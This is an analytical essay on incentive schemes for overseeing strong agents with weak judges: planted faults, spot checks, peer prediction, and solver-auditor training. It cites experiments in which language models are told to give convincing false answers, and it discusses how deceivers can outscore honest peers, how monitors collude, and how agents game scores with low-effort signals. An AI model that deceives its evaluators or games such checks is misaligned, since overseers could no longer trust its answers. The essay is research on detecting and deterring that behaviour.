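Robinson sees perfectly in Rahman's example. Suppose instead that he notices a planted fault only with probability q, even when he is careful, and never raises a false alarm. Monitoring now earns him 1 + q on average, while resting is still worth 2. To make monitoring worthwhile again, the principal has to multiply both payments by at least 1/q, which is 2 when q is 0.5 and 20 when q is 0.05.

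If no payment can exceed 100, the principal also has to plant more faults, deliberately spoiling a share 1/(100q) of the jobs. That share is 2% for the better monitor and 20% for the weaker one. These are the same figures as before, because planting keeps the fault rate at the level where checking pays.

If q is zero, no payment works, because a careful Robinson and a lazy one give the same reports about the planted faults, and withholding pay for a miss penalises both alike. The principal could plant only faults that Robinson can see, but this would keep him alert only to those types. If Robinson recognises fault types 1 to 5 and a strong agent knows types 1 to 8, planting types 1 to 5 gives Robinson a reason to look for them but makes types 6 to 8 no more likely to be caught. Planting the harder types still helps the principal measure what Robinson can detect. If he reliably catches the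 easy faults but keeps missing type 7, the principal learns that it needs someone else to check for type 7.

Someone still has to know how to make a type 7 fault. In Rahman's contract the principal tells the worker to do it, so a principal with no expertise could in theory ask the strong agent for a mistake that only a strong agent would understand. But the strong agent would then choose the test and know when it was happening. Rahman concedes that the worker could tell the monitor what the principal had asked for, and that nothing in the two-person contract can stop the monitor from buying this information. Adding a second worker makes a collusion-proof version possible.

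Collusion is a more general problem when monitors watch one another. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) assumes that each guardian in a chain monitors the next and that neighbours can make corrupt deals to avoid punishments. Under these assumptions, monitoring fails completely unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited.

### How many peers must observe each player

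In Kandori's 1992 model, victims always recognise cheating. Several later papers study whether a group can still cooperate when its members have only private observations but can talk about them. The answers depend on how many people observe each player and how well.

Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, assume that at least two others observe each player and that players can publicly announce what they saw. If the players are patient enough, they can then sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. Obara (2005), in *Folk Theorem with Communication*, explains why this argument needs a second observer. Nobody could contradict a single observer who lied, but if two observers disagree, the group knows something is wrong and can punish both severely. The argument therefore needs at least three players,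 including the one being observed.

Those observers see perfectly, whereas *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Compte, 1998) allows for noisy observations and requires two independent monitors for each player. Obara explains that a "monitor" here can be a group of players whose combined signals reveal a deviation. The two groups can't overlap or include the player they monitor.

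Noise adds a difficulty because players don't want to trigger a punishment that will hurt them too. With three or more players, the group can rely on reports from people who have no stake in the result. In Compte's model, players also save their observations and reveal them together after many rounds. A long record gives a better statistical test than a single round, so the group wastes less on punishment. Compte has no equivalent folk theorem for two players, although two players can almost always get close to an efficient outcome.

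Kandori and Matsushima also need at least three players, but for a different reason. The others must be able to tell one player's deviation from another's. They can then fine the deviator and give the money to the other player, which punishes the deviation without making the group poorer. The fine depends only on reports from everybody else, so neither of the two can gain by lying. Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, found a related condition for players who interact only with their neighbours on a network. A folk theorem holds exactly when no two players have the same set of neighbours, presumably because those neighbours couldn't otherwise tell which of the two was to blame.

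Obara shows that a single monitor can be enough, even with only two players, if their observations are correlated, because a false report will then tend to look odd beside the other player's. So there is no universal minimum number of observers. But Obara notes that all of this work assumes some version of the condition that a player's deviation changes what the others observe. More exactly, the condition is that no deviation, and no random mixture of deviations, produces the same pattern of signals as good conduct.

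Adding observers gives people a reason to report what they saw, but it doesn't help anyone see more. If only one member of a group of ten recognises a certain fault, that fault has one observer rather than nine. Aoyagi (2005) points out that a player's monitors may differ in what they can observe, so the number of monitors can overstate how many would notice a given fault. Two reviewers with the same blind spot will honestly agree that the work is sound. If only one reviewer sees the fault, punishing disagreement gives that reviewer a reason to keep quiet.

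### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that peer prediction, which scores agents' reports against one another, can fail even when every agent is capable of good work. Their main example is students grading one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort, or glance at its length and formatting, which takes almost none. If all the students grade by length, their grades will agree closely.

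Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, propose paying graders for agreeing on an essay, minus the agreement expected from their grades on other essays. Graders who pass every essay then earn nothing. They prove that graders earn the most in the equilibrium where all of them make a full effort and report honestly, even when they differ in ability, as long as none is worse than a coin toss.

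Subtracting chance agreement doesn't stop graders from judging by length, because length varies from essay to essay just as quality does. Suppose half the essays deserve to pass and careful graders are right 80% of the time. Two careful graders agree on 68% of essays, and chance alone would give 50%, so each scores 0.18. If half the essays are long and both graders pass only those, they always agree, and each scores 0.5 without reading the essays.

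Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable for a broad class of schemes. They call a scheme universal if it works for any group of three or more agents and the principal can run it without knowing in advance how the agents' observations are distributed. For any universal scheme that relies only on the agents' reports, there are situations where all the agents would be better off reporting something easy and irrelevant.

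Suppose a scheme gets agents to report what they learned by careful work, and a signal that takes no effort to observe, such as length, happens to follow exactly the same statistical pattern. If everybody reports that signal instead, the reports look the same to the principal, so the agents receive the same payments without the effort.

The theorem shows only that no scheme in the class can guarantee that honest work is the most rewarding equilibrium in every situation. Honest work may still be an equilibrium, and agents may still choose it over the signal that takes less effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh avoid the result by assuming that graders can learn nothing about an item except its quality. That assumption is hard to accept for essays or code, since anyone can see how long they are.

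### Random checks against a trusted report

Gao and colleagues recommend a much simpler scheme. The principal sometimes obtains a trusted report, such as a teaching assistant's grade, and pays the student according to how well the two agree. Otherwise the student gets a fixed amount. The trusted report can be noisy as long as it is unbiased. The smallest sufficient rate of checking is

p = c / (average reward for careful work when checked − average reward for guesswork when checked),

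where c is the cost of careful work. Above this rate, honest work is each student's best choice whatever the others do.

In the same example, suppose that grading an essay carefully takes effort worth 1 unit of pay, that the teaching assistant is always right, and that a student is paid 20 times their accuracy above chance when checked. A careful student who is right 80% of the time gets 20 × 0.3 = 6 units from a check, and one who goes by length gets nothing. Checking one essay in six is therefore enough to make up for the effort of careful grading.

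Gao and colleagues prove that using peer prediction for the other five makes matters worse, even though those grades also contain information. If the principal pays 20 times the peer prediction score for unchecked essays, students who coordinate on length earn 10 for each of them, while honest students earn 3.6. The checks then have to compensate students for giving up that extra income, which flat pay would not offer, as well as for their effort. The principal would have to check about 60% of essays before honest grading paid everyone better than coordinating on length.

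The theorem behind this assumes that, when there are no checks and effort is free, coordinating on the low-effort signal is an equilibrium and rewards everyone more than honesty does. Gao and colleagues show that, under fairly natural assumptions, every universal scheme they knew of meets this condition. They also report that their own system worked well in a large class over three years. However, they ignore the total cost of the rewards, which is reasonable for grades but less so for wages.

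Spot checks get people to use the ability they have. In the example, a student who is right 60% of the time even when careful needs checks on half the essays, and one who is right 55% of the time needs checks on all of them. Below 55%, no rate of checking is enough, because careful work makes too little difference to the student's pay. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that anyone who expected a check would find careful work worthwhile.

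Gao and colleagues describe a variant by Luca de Alfaro and co-authors that lets a small number of trusted reports cover more students. It arranges the students in a tree. Trusted reports give the top layer a reason to be honest, and peer prediction extends that incentive to the lower layers. If the incentives at the top are strong enough, honesty is the only equilibrium. This result depends on students knowing which layer they are in.

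The tree could suit a group with unequal expertise if its strongest members are at the top. If a student is right 80% of the time, checking their grades against a perfect report gives them an advantage of 0.3 over guessing. The advantage falls to 0.18 when the grades are checked against those of another student who is right 80% of the time, and to 0.03 when the other student is right 55% of the time. A weak layer in the middle would therefore leave the students directly below it with very little reason to work.

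### Who can supply the outside check?

Planted faults and trusted reports both need somebody who knows the right answer. A teaching assistant can judge student essays, but in specialised work the peers themselves may be the only people who can judge.

Dutta, Levine and Modica (2017), in *Interventions when Social Norms are Endogenous*, model the resulting choice of monitor. The monitor receives the wrong impression of a colleague's effort with probability π, and suffers a fraction h of any punishment that the colleague receives, since the two may be friends. If the worst available punishment costs 1, the group can enforce effort that costs c only if

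(1 − 2π)(1 − h²) ≥ c.

The first factor equals q − f when a monitor makes both kinds of error equally often. The second factor is needed because a monitor who dislikes punishing a friend must be penalized for filing good reports, and the friend shares part of that penalty.

Suppose c is 0.3. An outsider with no ties to the worker (h = 0) but an error rate of 40% gives 0.2, which is too low. A colleague with an error rate of 10% and h = 0.5 gives 0.6, which is enough. In this case, competence matters more than independence. If the work were easy enough that the outsider was wrong only 15% of the time, the outsider would give 0.7 and be the better choice.

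Dutta and colleagues apply this to surgeons and police officers. Surgery takes more than a decade to learn, so outsiders judge it badly and surgeons are left to monitor one another. The model predicts that surgeons will have closer ties to their monitors and will get away with more. Their evidence is fairly casual, including the observation that doctors are never on time for appointments. Their remedy, which is more interesting, is to tax all surgeons according to the number of fatal surgical accidents, which outsiders can count even if they can't judge an operation. The tax would give the profession a reason to police itself more strictly.

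### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the economics of deterrence to a pair of AI models. A solver answers questions and can gain by giving a persuasive wrong answer. An auditor decides whether to check, earns a reward for catching a wrong answer, and pays for each audit and each false alarm. In the basic model an audit always reveals the truth. The two sides balance when

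share of good answers = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost)

audit rate = solver's gain from misbehaving / solver's penalty if caught.

With a reward of 100 for catching a fault, an audit cost of 1 and no charge for false alarms, 99% of answers are good. At a fault rate of 1%, a perfect auditor's expected reward for checking an answer equals the cost of checking it. The solver's penalty doesn't affect this rate. Doubling the penalty halves the amount of auditing but leaves the share of wrong answers unchanged, because the auditor checks less as soon as the solver improves.

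Agarwal and colleagues also consider audits that can reach the wrong verdict. Assuming the solver makes no unintended errors, the required audit rate is higher by a factor of 1/(q − f). If the penalty is four times the gain, auditing a quarter of answers is enough when verdicts are perfect, but half must be audited when q − f is 0.5. If q − f is below 0.25, even auditing every answer is not enough.

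Training does not reliably settle into this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues changed the rewards during training. In their experiment, a solver wrote Python code or declined to answer, and an auditor could write a short test meant to expose a bug. Both were Qwen models with 7 billion parameters. A controller chose among eight reward schemes, favouring those that had given good results but still trying the others.

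Over 80 rounds, the share of problems the solver answered wrongly fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. Three comparison runs, two with fixed rewards and one that trained the solver alone, ended between 59.8% and 62.2%. The solver's final rate was 52% lower than the best of these. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate coding benchmark, it answered 56.75% wrongly, compared with 84% for a model trained with a fixed reward for correct answers.

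Some of this improvement came from the solver declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench the new solver was right more often when it answered, but it solved fewer problems overall than the fixed-reward model. It also scored below the untrained model on an estimate of the principal's measure of value, which penalises excessive caution as well as undetected errors. Each method had only one training run, so luck may explain part of the difference.

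The experiment offers encouraging evidence that an auditor can be motivated, but little evidence about blind spots, because the two models were the same size and the rewards depended on running every solution against the benchmark's own tests. In Gao and colleagues' terms, the principal had a trusted report on every answer.

### Can a group learn to see more?

One reply to the sceptics is that a group can get better at detecting faults. The auditor in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment could prove a bug by writing a test and having a computer run it, instead of relying on argument. If a better tool raises q, the chance that a check detects a fault, from 0.05 to 0.5, the necessary penalty falls from 20 times the gain to twice the gain, and the fault rate at which checking is worthwhile falls from 20% to 2%.

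Rahman gives a formal version of this reply. If the other agents can act in enough different ways, compared with the number of ways one agent might deviate, then almost every monitoring arrangement makes every deviation detectable, even if only one person observes anything and the observation is a yes or no. To escape detection, a deviation has to look like good conduct under every combination of the others' actions, and one that does so under some combinations will usually fail to under others.

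"Almost every" applies to arrangements drawn at random, but a strong agent can search for the exceptions. A deviation can also be barely detectable. If q − f is 0.001, deterrence requires a penalty 1,000 times the gain.

Explanations can also help a weak reviewer, though a dishonest explanation can make q − f smaller. A rival expert may be more useful, because checking a fault someone has pointed out is often easier than finding it. A reviewer who would never have noticed that a calculation divides by zero can confirm it once a rival names the line. But the rival must be able to see the fault and have something to gain by exposing it.

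## The case for scoring strong agents against one another

A weak reviewer who can't find a fault might still hear about it from a stronger agent, but the stronger agent needs a reason to report it when nobody can confirm what it says. Peer prediction is meant to supply that reason by scoring each agent's report against other agents' reports. A judge compares the reports but doesn't have to know which ones are right. If this works, a principal with only a weak judge could still get honest reports from strong agents.

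### Credit for predicting a peer

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the original peer prediction scheme in 2005. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) describe it as a kind of bet in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*. An agent reports what it saw, the principal turns that report into a forecast of what another agent will say, and the agent's pay depends on how accurate the forecast is.

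Many newer versions score how much the report improves the forecast. Call the agent being scored the source and the other agent the target. The source earns

log P(target's answer given source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

where P is the probability that the judge assigns. The score is positive if seeing the source's answer made the target's answer less surprising.

Suppose two inspectors, a source and a target, examine the same bridge separately. Half of all bridges have a fault, and each inspector is right 80% of the time, so they agree on 68% of bridges. A judge who knows these figures but can't inspect a bridge first forecasts a 50% chance that the target will report a fault. If the source reports one, the judge raises the forecast to 68%. The source then earns log(0.68/0.5), or about 0.31, if the target also reports a fault, and log(0.32/0.5), or about −0.45, if not.

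An honest source scores 0.066 on average, one who calls every bridge sound scores −0.069, and one who always reports the opposite of what they saw scores −0.205. Honesty therefore scores best as long as the target is honest, even though the judge never looks at a bridge.

This works because the bridge is the only thing the inspectors have in common, so one report can help predict the other only if it carries information about the bridge. The average score for honest reporting equals the mutual information between the two reports, which measures how much the judge can learn about one from the other. The data-processing inequality implies that an agent can't increase this quantity by distorting its own report, since distortion adds no information.

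However, answers can predict one another without being true. If both inspectors swapped the words "sound" and "faulty", their reports would predict each other just as well. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proves that truth is the best strategy in a related scheme, but only up to this kind of relabelling. Inspectors could also report something easier to see than faults, as Gao and colleagues' students could by grading essays on length.

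The score also depends on both agents' ability. If one inspector is right 80% of the time and the other only 60%, the average score falls from 0.066 to 0.007, whichever of them is the source. A strong inspector paired with a weak one therefore scores no higher than the weak one and has little reason to work hard.

### Experts who know what novices will say

Peer prediction can suppress expertise. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give the example of asking people which US state is closest to Africa. Most will guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows this probably also knows what everyone else will guess, and might say Florida to agree with them. The paper's solution relies on the assumption that agents with more expertise, or who make more effort, know what agents with less will believe.

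A puzzle from a talk by Qiu, Carroll and Allen on *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* shows how this could help a judge. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn before it returns to its starting point? The correct answer is 4, because the trip around the larger circle adds one turn to the obvious answer of 3. People who know that the answer is 4 can often predict that others will say 3, but people who say 3 are unlikely to predict that others will say 4. A judge who can't solve the puzzle could still identify the stronger participant by comparing the predictions.

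Kong and Schoenebeck's assumption describes nested expertise. When expertise overlaps, neither agent can fully predict the other, so the comparison may not rank them.

The scheme rewards graders separately for each type of signal, such as an essay's length or quality. Each reward depends on how much information a grader's report adds about a peer's signal once the peer's signals that take less effort to obtain are known. For instance, a principal could look only at essays without typos and check whether graders still agree on which ones are good.

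In their main example, ten graders assess an essay. Half of all essays are good, and quality matches the standard of writing 80% of the time. Length has nothing to do with either. Graders always get the length right, recognise good or bad writing 90% of the time, and judge quality correctly 70% of the time. The information that one grader's signals provide about another's is:

| What the grader looks at | About length | About writing, beyond length | About quality, beyond both | Total |
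| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |
| Length and writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 0.9190 |
| Length, writing and quality | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 0.9305 |

A grader who ignores quality earns 0.9190 of the 0.9305 units, or almost 99%. If the principal paid the same for every unit, hardly any graders would judge quality. The scheme must therefore weight the quality column much more heavily, where careful grading earns 0.0115 and looking only at length and writing earns 0.0041.

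The size of the weights depends on how much effort grading takes. Kong and Schoenebeck suppose that two of the ten graders can assess writing with 2 units of effort and quality with 5, while the other eight need 4 and 10. The weights they find that cost the principal least are about 424 for quality, 0.56 for writing and almost nothing for length. A careful grader then earns just over 5, which covers the effort of only the two efficient graders. Grading by length and writing earns about 1.9, which doesn't cover anyone's effort. The scheme therefore pays only the two people who can judge quality with the least effort, even though the principal didn't know who they were.

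A weight of 424 also magnifies mistakes. If the principal's estimate of the information about quality is off by 0.01, the grader's pay changes by more than 4, nearly the whole cost of careful grading. Kong and Schoenebeck use estimates that are right on average and assume that graders care only about average pay, but many people would dislike such unpredictable pay. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for rankings that still works when participants are risk-averse or differ from one another. But it rewards agreement between rankings and doesn't pay extra for what only experts know.

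The principal also has to know which signals take little effort to produce, or learn this from many tasks. Kong and Schoenebeck's hierarchy is a substantial assumption, and without something like it, Gao and colleagues' impossibility result would apply. Sometimes the low-effort signal is easy to obtain. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* applies a similar idea to workers who may be copying their answers from a language model. The principal gets the model's own labels and scores the workers on how their answers correlate with one another after accounting for those labels.

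### The lone expert

Kong and Schoenebeck require at least two graders who would find it worthwhile to judge quality. The scheme scores each grader's view of quality against another grader's, so a single careful grader would have nobody to match, and the quality column would disappear. Careful work would still raise that grader's information about other people's writing signals from 0.2218 to 0.2259, but at a weight of 0.56 this would add only about 0.002 to their pay for 3 more units of effort.

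Even this tiny reward depends on quality being a clue to the writing. When an expert's extra knowledge says nothing about what the peers will report, the reward is exactly zero under any payment rule. Let C be the cheap signals that the expert sees, E the extra signal that only the expert sees, and R the peers' reports. The principal pays w(r, R) when the expert reports r. The expert's expected pay is

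Σ P(R given C and E) × w(r, R),

summed over all possible peer reports. Suppose the peers' reports carry no information about E once C is known. Then P(R given C and E) is the same as P(R given C), and E drops out of the sum. An expert who has found a serious fault expects the same pay for each possible report as one who has found nothing. The principal can make the expert indifferent between revealing the fault and hiding it, but can't make revealing it strictly better only when the fault is there. If speaking up takes any effort or causes any trouble, the expert will keep quiet.

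This is the sceptics' argument about undetectable misconduct from the reporter's point of view. The derivation assumes that the principal has no other evidence, such as a trusted report or a later accident, and that the peers answer without seeing what the expert wrote.

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of someone labelling a photograph of an Iberian lynx. If the scheme rewards matching answers and few others will recognise the lynx as Iberian, that person does better to write only "lynx". A well-calibrated log score would remove the penalty for being specific, but it still wouldn't reward adding "Iberian" if no peer's answer depended on it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a related failure in an AI-assisted research project. One proposed method used peer prediction to elicit honest grades, and an internal reviewer rejected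 it. When the report used for scoring is independent of what an agent knows, the agent does at least as well by always giving the same answer as by answering honestly.

Adding a second expert makes honesty an equilibrium, but there may be another in which both experts report only signals that take little effort to obtain. If one expert does this, the other is in the lone expert's position and has no reason to make the effort to say more. Both might earn more if they spoke up together, but neither gains by doing so alone.

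Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the lone-expert problem in their talk and suggest making the group large and diverse, so that no agent can be sure it is the only one to know something. This helps only a little if the knowledge is rare. An expert who thinks there is a 1% chance that a randomly chosen peer shares its knowledge can expect at most 1% of the reward it would get if scored against a fellow expert, so the principal would have to make the reward at least 100 times as large to compensate. The speaker was not satisfied with this solution and called it more of a heuristic.

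### A weak judge and strong participants

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Several participants answer a question, and in each pairing one is the source and the other the target. A judge reads three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question with the source's answer, and predicts the target's answer. The source's score is the log probability the judge gives to the target's actual answer, minus the log probability it gives without seeing any of the source's answers. These scores are averaged over all targets and judges to give each participant's final score. The judge can also be scored on its predictions, which rewards honest reporting of its probabilities.

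Their first theorem is that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. The theorem assumes that all participants and judges start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, and that the judges apply those beliefs correctly. It also treats a lie as a transformation of the one answer the participant privately believes. This excludes Gao and colleagues' worry that participants might coordinate on an irrelevant signal.

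The second theorem allows beliefs to differ. Participants' and judges' beliefs must come independently from the same population, and there are limits on how informative one answer can be about another (I) and on how far two agents can disagree about the probability of an answer (L). Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, with probability 1 − δ, if the numbers of participants and judges are both at least

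16(I + L)/ε × log((I + L)/ε + number of possible answers/δ).

Here ε is the most that an agent could gain by lying. The required groups can be very large. For a question with four possible answers, with I + L = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 judges. If the answer can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. An ε of 0.1 is also lenient, because the honest inspectors in the earlier example earned only 0.066. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so smaller groups might do well in practice. Still, the theorem gives little assurance about experiments with four participants and one judge.

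Qiu and colleagues tested in one such experiment whether the scores could repair a dishonest model. They used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and hid the correct answers from the scoring system. First they trained Llama 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Four copies of Llama 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, then supplied new answers, and a model with only 135 million parameters acted as the judge. Training on 120,000 pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on a judge's direct ratings of the answers, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

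Three of the four participants answered honestly, and the scores helped pick out their answers, so the knowledge came from the participants rather than the tiny judge. This result is useful to a principal who has capable, mostly honest participants but no capable judge. It doesn't show that a weak judge could recover knowledge that the participants lacked or were all hiding.

Another set of experiments tested whether scores could distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones. The participants in each test were copies of one model, with 2B, 8B or 27B parameters, and some were told to give false but highly convincing answers. The judges had between 0.135B and 7B parameters. Peer prediction identified the deceptive copies better as the participants grew larger relative to the judge, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times the judge's size. Direct ratings did worse than random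 guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, presumably because the judges found the false answers convincing.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the judge to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the informant's testimony makes little difference. A weak juror depends on it, so honest testimony greatly improves the juror's predictions and misleading testimony makes them much worse. This widens the gap between the scores for honest and misleading testimony.

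The explanation is plausible, but it can't hold for an arbitrarily weak judge. A judge who couldn't understand the testimony at all would make the same prediction with or without it, so every source would score zero. The judge has to recognise that two long answers are related, which takes some ability, though less than knowing whether either is correct.

Three further checks support the result. The pattern held when participants came from different model families, so it didn't depend on honest copies of one model sounding alike. It also appeared with MisleadLM, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. In a simpler test of ability, a 7B judge's scores tended to rank Llama models with 8B, 70B and 405B parameters correctly.

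The results for individual pairs of models are less consistent. Qiu and colleagues had an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answer each question, and counted how often the honest copy scored higher. It did so on 80% of questions with a 0.36B judge and 3B participants, but on only 44% with a 3B judge and 7B participants. With a 7B judge and 1.5B participants, the figure was 81%, so good results did not always require participants much larger than the judge.

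These figures can go into the deterrence condition. Suppose the principal penalises whichever of two participants scores lower. If both are honest, each is penalised half the time. In the 80% case, a participant who switches to deception is penalised about 80% of the time, so q − f is 0.3 and the penalty has to be at least 3.3 times the gain. In the 44% case, switching makes the penalty less likely, so no penalty would deter deception.

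### When deception scores well

Qiu and colleagues proved theorems for the case where one agent lies and the others stay honest. They also tested groups of four Llama 8B participants with one, two or three deceivers. With a 7B judge, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but deceivers scored better once they made up half the group. With a 0.36B judge, honest participants still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed with three.

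They also asked how a participant's score would change if it alone switched between honesty and deception. With the 0.36B judge, honesty scored better overall in every group by this measure. That is encouraging if agents choose their own strategies to raise their own scores. But the paper's training method compares different participants' answers and teaches the model to prefer the highest-scoring one, so it would train the model to deceive when deceivers outscore honest participants.

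Catching deliberate deception is also different from predicting which answers are correct. In a separate comparison, the participants had between 0.5B and 8B parameters, and Qiu and colleagues measured how the scores correlated with correctness:

| Size of judge | Peer prediction | Direct rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36B | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
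| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, and that their scores correlate better when averaged over whole subjects (0.50). That doesn't explain the negative correlations with a 7B judge, where higher scores went to answers that were more often wrong. The highest correlation in the table comes from asking the 7B judge directly, so a principal with a judge about as able as the participants should probably ask it directly, at least if deception isn't the main concern.

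Performance also varied greatly by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents in scientific subjects have more similar expectations about one another's answers, as their theory requires. Reasoning may also leave more evidence for a peer to use, because a correct derivation helps predict another, while knowing an isolated fact is little help in predicting who else knows it.

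They recommend choosing a judge by testing several on a small set of questions with known answers. This is sensible because the results depend so much on the judge, but the principal then needs some trusted reports after all. If the known answers cover only easy questions, the test might select a judge whose scores fail on the hard ones.

### What other tests have found

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, give the judge an easier task, which is to decide whether two responses come from the same source, such as one article that both summarise. The score is the chance that the judge answers "same" when the source is the same, minus the chance that it answers "same" when the sources differ. This is q − f again, with a shared source in place of a fault.

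They tested the same-source score and two log-based schemes on about 30 types of AI agent in each of ten domains. Some agents did the task faithfully, while others manipulated their answers or made little effort. In translation and summarisation, the same-source score was fairly good at telling pairs of faithful agents from pairs with one bad agent, reaching 0.70 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. On reviews of machine-learning papers, it reached only 0.54. The log-based schemes got 0.48 and 0.42 on those reviews, so they tended to rank the bad pairs higher, and direct judging did no better than chance.

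That exception is discouraging because reviewing research is much closer to the work for which principals need expert peers. Robertson and Koyejo attribute it to reviews being much shorter than the papers they assess. Two honest reviewers may discuss quite different parts of a paper, and then one review is little help in predicting the other. The same could happen whenever strong agents find different faults.

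Shared patterns can also inflate the scores. When Robertson and Koyejo inserted short markers into responses at regular intervals, the score under one log-based scheme rose by 0.97 although the content hadn't improved. The same-source score rose by only 0.11 and remained useful for telling agents apart. They didn't test agents that deliberately add unhelpful detail to match their peers, and their guarantee doesn't cover this strategy.

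*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of scores on seven sets of reviews, summaries and answers. Direct judging by a language model agreed best with human ratings but was vulnerable to manipulations such as adding filler or making claims more extreme. Scores based on mutual information were much more resistant. The most robust score overall is computed by splitting a reference text into separate statements, checking whether the candidate text supports each one, and subtracting its support for statements about an unrelated task.

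These scores only estimate how much information two texts share. Xu and colleagues show that if the estimate is never off by more than ε, manipulation can raise the expected score by at most 2ε. They caution that ε may be large for manipulated texts unlike anything the judge has seen. A strong agent trying to cheat would look for such texts.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found a similar weakness in other methods for getting answers from models without an answer key. When the task was to label online comments as sexually explicit or not, all but one of the methods produced labels that matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better. Toxicity seems to have been the more salient feature, and when a method looks for a consistent pattern, finding one doesn't show that it's the pattern the principal wanted.

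Evidence from people is no stronger. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for eliciting honest reports without verifying them and concluded that the evidence that they work was too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. Many are so complicated that participants don't understand how their reports affect their pay. Kong and colleagues describe an experiment in which online workers reported truthfully more often for a flat payment than under peer prediction. However, the task took little effort, and nobody had told the workers that honesty was an equilibrium.

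One of the more promising results Lehmann reviews comes from a trial of 1,284 people by Ezra Karger and co-authors. Some participants were told they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. These participants' own forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of people with no such incentive. This supports using known experts as a reference for weaker participants, but leaves open how to reward the experts.

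Shared mistakes are also a problem, because answers with the same error help predict one another just as correct answers do. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the ten AI judges in their main test provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

### Asking the same worker again

If no other agent knows enough to serve as a peer, the principal might use another copy of the agent it wants to score. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, proposes scoring an agent against its own repeated runs. This is practical for AI models, which can answer a question many times without remembering their previous answers.

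In the simpler of Robertson's two versions, the worker answers the same task in two separate runs. If the answers don't match, its reward is −1. If they match, the principal gives it randomly chosen new tasks until it gives that answer again, and the reward is the number of new tasks minus 1. A critic decides which answers count as the same. On average, the reward equals a measure of how much information the answer retains about the task.

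Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of bridge design, one sound and nine with different faults. A worker that labels every design correctly always matches itself, and its label takes ten new designs on average to come up again, so it scores 9. A worker that calls every design sound also always matches itself, but its label comes up again on the next design, so it scores 0. A worker that picks one of the ten labels at random also scores 0 on average, because its repeated answer fails to match nine times out of ten.

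This avoids the lone-expert result, since the payment no longer depends on what weaker peers report. If no weaker peer can recognise a certain fault but the worker can, its other runs can too. Calling designs with that fault sound would merge two of the ten labels and reduce the average payment from 9 to 8, so the worker has a reason to reveal the difference.

But the worker has no reason to describe the difference correctly. If it always swaps the labels for two faults, or always calls one faulty design sound and the sound design faulty, it still scores 9. Robertson states in the proof that relabelling does not change the score. The score also rewards any information about the task, including irrelevant information. A worker that sorted designs by length into ten equally common groups would score 9 without looking for faults.

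Repetition alone can't expose a consistent blind spot, because a worker that misses a fault every time will give the same answer on every run. It can reveal uncertainty, since a worker that sees the fault only on some runs will give different answers. The worker with the blind spot may score lower than one that could see the fault, but a principal who doesn't know how many kinds of design there are can't tell that anything is missing.

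The test also has practical limits. Robertson assumes that the worker keeps the same strategy throughout and doesn't react to the test's history. The number of runs is random and has no upper limit, though its average is finite. If a fault appears in one design in 1,000, it takes about 1,000 new designs on average to see a correct report of it again, and payments for rare answers vary widely. Robertson gives a computer-checked proof of the main results but reports no experiments with language models.

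Different systems can replace repeated runs in Robertson's scheme only if they give each answer with the same probability as the original worker. Such systems would miss the same faults. To find a consistent blind spot, the principal needs an agent that doesn't share it and a way to tell which agent is right when the two disagree.

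## The case for having strong systems criticise each other before a weaker judge

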